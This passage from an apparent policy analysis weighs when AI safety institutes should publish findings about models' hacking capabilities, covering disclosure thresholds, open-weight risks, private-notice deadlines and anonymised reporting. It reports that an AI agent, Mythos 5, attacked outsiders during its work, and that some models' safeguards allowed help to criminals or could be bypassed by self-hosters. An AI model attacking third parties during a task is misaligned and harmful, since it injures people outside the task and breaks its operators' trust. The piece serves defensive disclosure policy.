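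A 32% chance is well below the 58% publication threshold for moderate harm and far above the 1.4% threshold for severe harm. For harms between these two levels, a second test can be worth waiting for. If the harm is £10 million a month and the other assumptions stay the same, publishing after one flag has an expected value of about £8.2 million. Waiting two weeks for a second test, and publishing only if it also flags the model, has an expected value of about £9.6 million. At £100 million a month, the regulator shouldn't wait, because it would publish even if the second test did not flag the model.

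### Warnings that inform attackers

Unlike a warning that a toaster can catch fire, a warning that a model is good at hacking may attract exactly the people the regulator is worried about. The most useful fact for a criminal in the Kimi K3 assessment was probably that the model's safeguards let it help, rather than its score. UK AISI's comparison of open-weight models also reported that an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. Defenders can use these figures to judge how cheap attacks are becoming, but attackers can use them to compare what each model would cost them.

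This extra harm reduces the benefit of a correct warning. If the warning in the moderate-harm example helps attackers do £1 million of damage, the threshold rises from 58% to 66%. If the announcement helps attackers more than it helps everyone else, the regulator shouldn't publish it in that form, even if the regulator is certain that the finding is correct.

The loss is smaller if attackers could easily have found out anyway. Anyone can run ExploitBench, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai itself published GLM-5.3's scores on it and on another hacking benchmark. Developers have a commercial reason to publish such scores, because a model that can find flaws for criminals can also help companies find and fix them. Chatham House mentions that some cynics dismissed OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in as a scare story meant to show off OpenAI's technology.

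A false alarm about a dangerous capability may therefore harm the developer less than a false alarm about a data leak, and might even win it customers. By the same reasoning, the report that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" its American rivals could have hurt Moonshot more than a report that the model was dangerous. According to NIST, Z.ai has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, so an event study of its share price would be a good way to test this.

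### Models that nobody can recall

UK AISI says that releasing a dangerous open-weight model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer can't recall the model, monitor copies or block users, and the safeguards may not last. NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

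Official warnings about these models have mostly come after release. The table adds NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* to the reports already described.

| Model | Publisher | Date of report | Could people already download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | CAISI | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 12 December 2025 | Yes, for five weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 1 May 2026 | Yes |
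| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 17 July 2026 | Yes, for a month |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI | 23 July 2026 | No, but four days later |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute | 30 October 2026 | Yes, for about two months |

Once an open-weight model is released, a warning cannot stop it from spreading, but the owners of systems it might attack can still act on the warning. They need notice well before the model exists. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and it describes this gap as time to prepare. A government can give defenders several months' notice if it publicises a new capability when it first appears in a closed model, rather than waiting to test an open-weight model.

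### Private notice with a deadline

Software security has a long-established way to handle findings that could help attackers. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline for fixing it, often 90 days. The researcher publishes the finding when the deadline arrives, whether or not the fix is ready. The maker gets a fair chance to respond but can't keep the finding secret by doing nothing. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored using this approach for flaws in AI safeguards.

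Telling the developer before publishing suits closed models well. If testers find a way past a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can change the filter for every user at once, perhaps within days. The testers can then check the fix before they publish, and the developer has time to show them any mistake in the test. A 90-day deadline would be too long for many AI models, since the developer might have released a replacement by then.

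For an open-weight model, the deadline that matters is the release of the weights. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights just 11 days after launching the model, and the testers needed seven of those days. They could have used the other four to ask Moonshot privately for a delay. The timing would have been difficult because, according to The Decoder, a White House official had just accused the company of copying an Anthropic model. If Moonshot had refused, defenders would have lost only four days' warning about a model that was well behind the best closed ones.

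Longer delays are possible when the developer wants them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. If an institute had been among those partners, it could have reported a serious problem in time for Z.ai to act on it.

The comparison with software no longer holds once a model's weights are public. A software fix protects everyone who installs it, but criminals can keep using the old version of a model after its developer issues a safer one. Testers then have to privately notify the people who can still reduce the harm. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a web browser, for example, the testers should tell the browser's maker and start the deadline from that notice.

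### Leaving out names or methods

In May 2024 UK AISI published test results for five models under the pseudonyms Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to Longterm Wiki. Its later trend reports plot the best result so far in each area, which shows how quickly models are improving without ranking them. For example, UK AISI reported that models began completing expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, having managed only apprentice-level ones in 2023. A company deciding how much to spend on security can use that finding without knowing which model completed the tasks.

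Naming a model matters more when the model endangers the people using it. A company that lets an AI agent work unsupervised needs to know that Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, because the company could choose a different agent or cut off internet access. It gains much less from learning which closed model is best at breaking into networks, while a criminal gains more. Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the model's scores, leaving the model's name out of an official report hides nothing from criminals and makes the report harder for everyone else to use.

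If an institute explains exactly how it got a model to do something dangerous, attackers can copy the method, but if it explains nothing, outsiders can't check for any of the errors described above. The institute can share the full method in confidence with the developer and a second institute, and publish the score, the number of attempts, the budget and whether the second institute's test confirmed the result. The developer still won't be able to discuss the details of the public result freely, and readers will have to trust the second institute, which may depend on the same developers for access.
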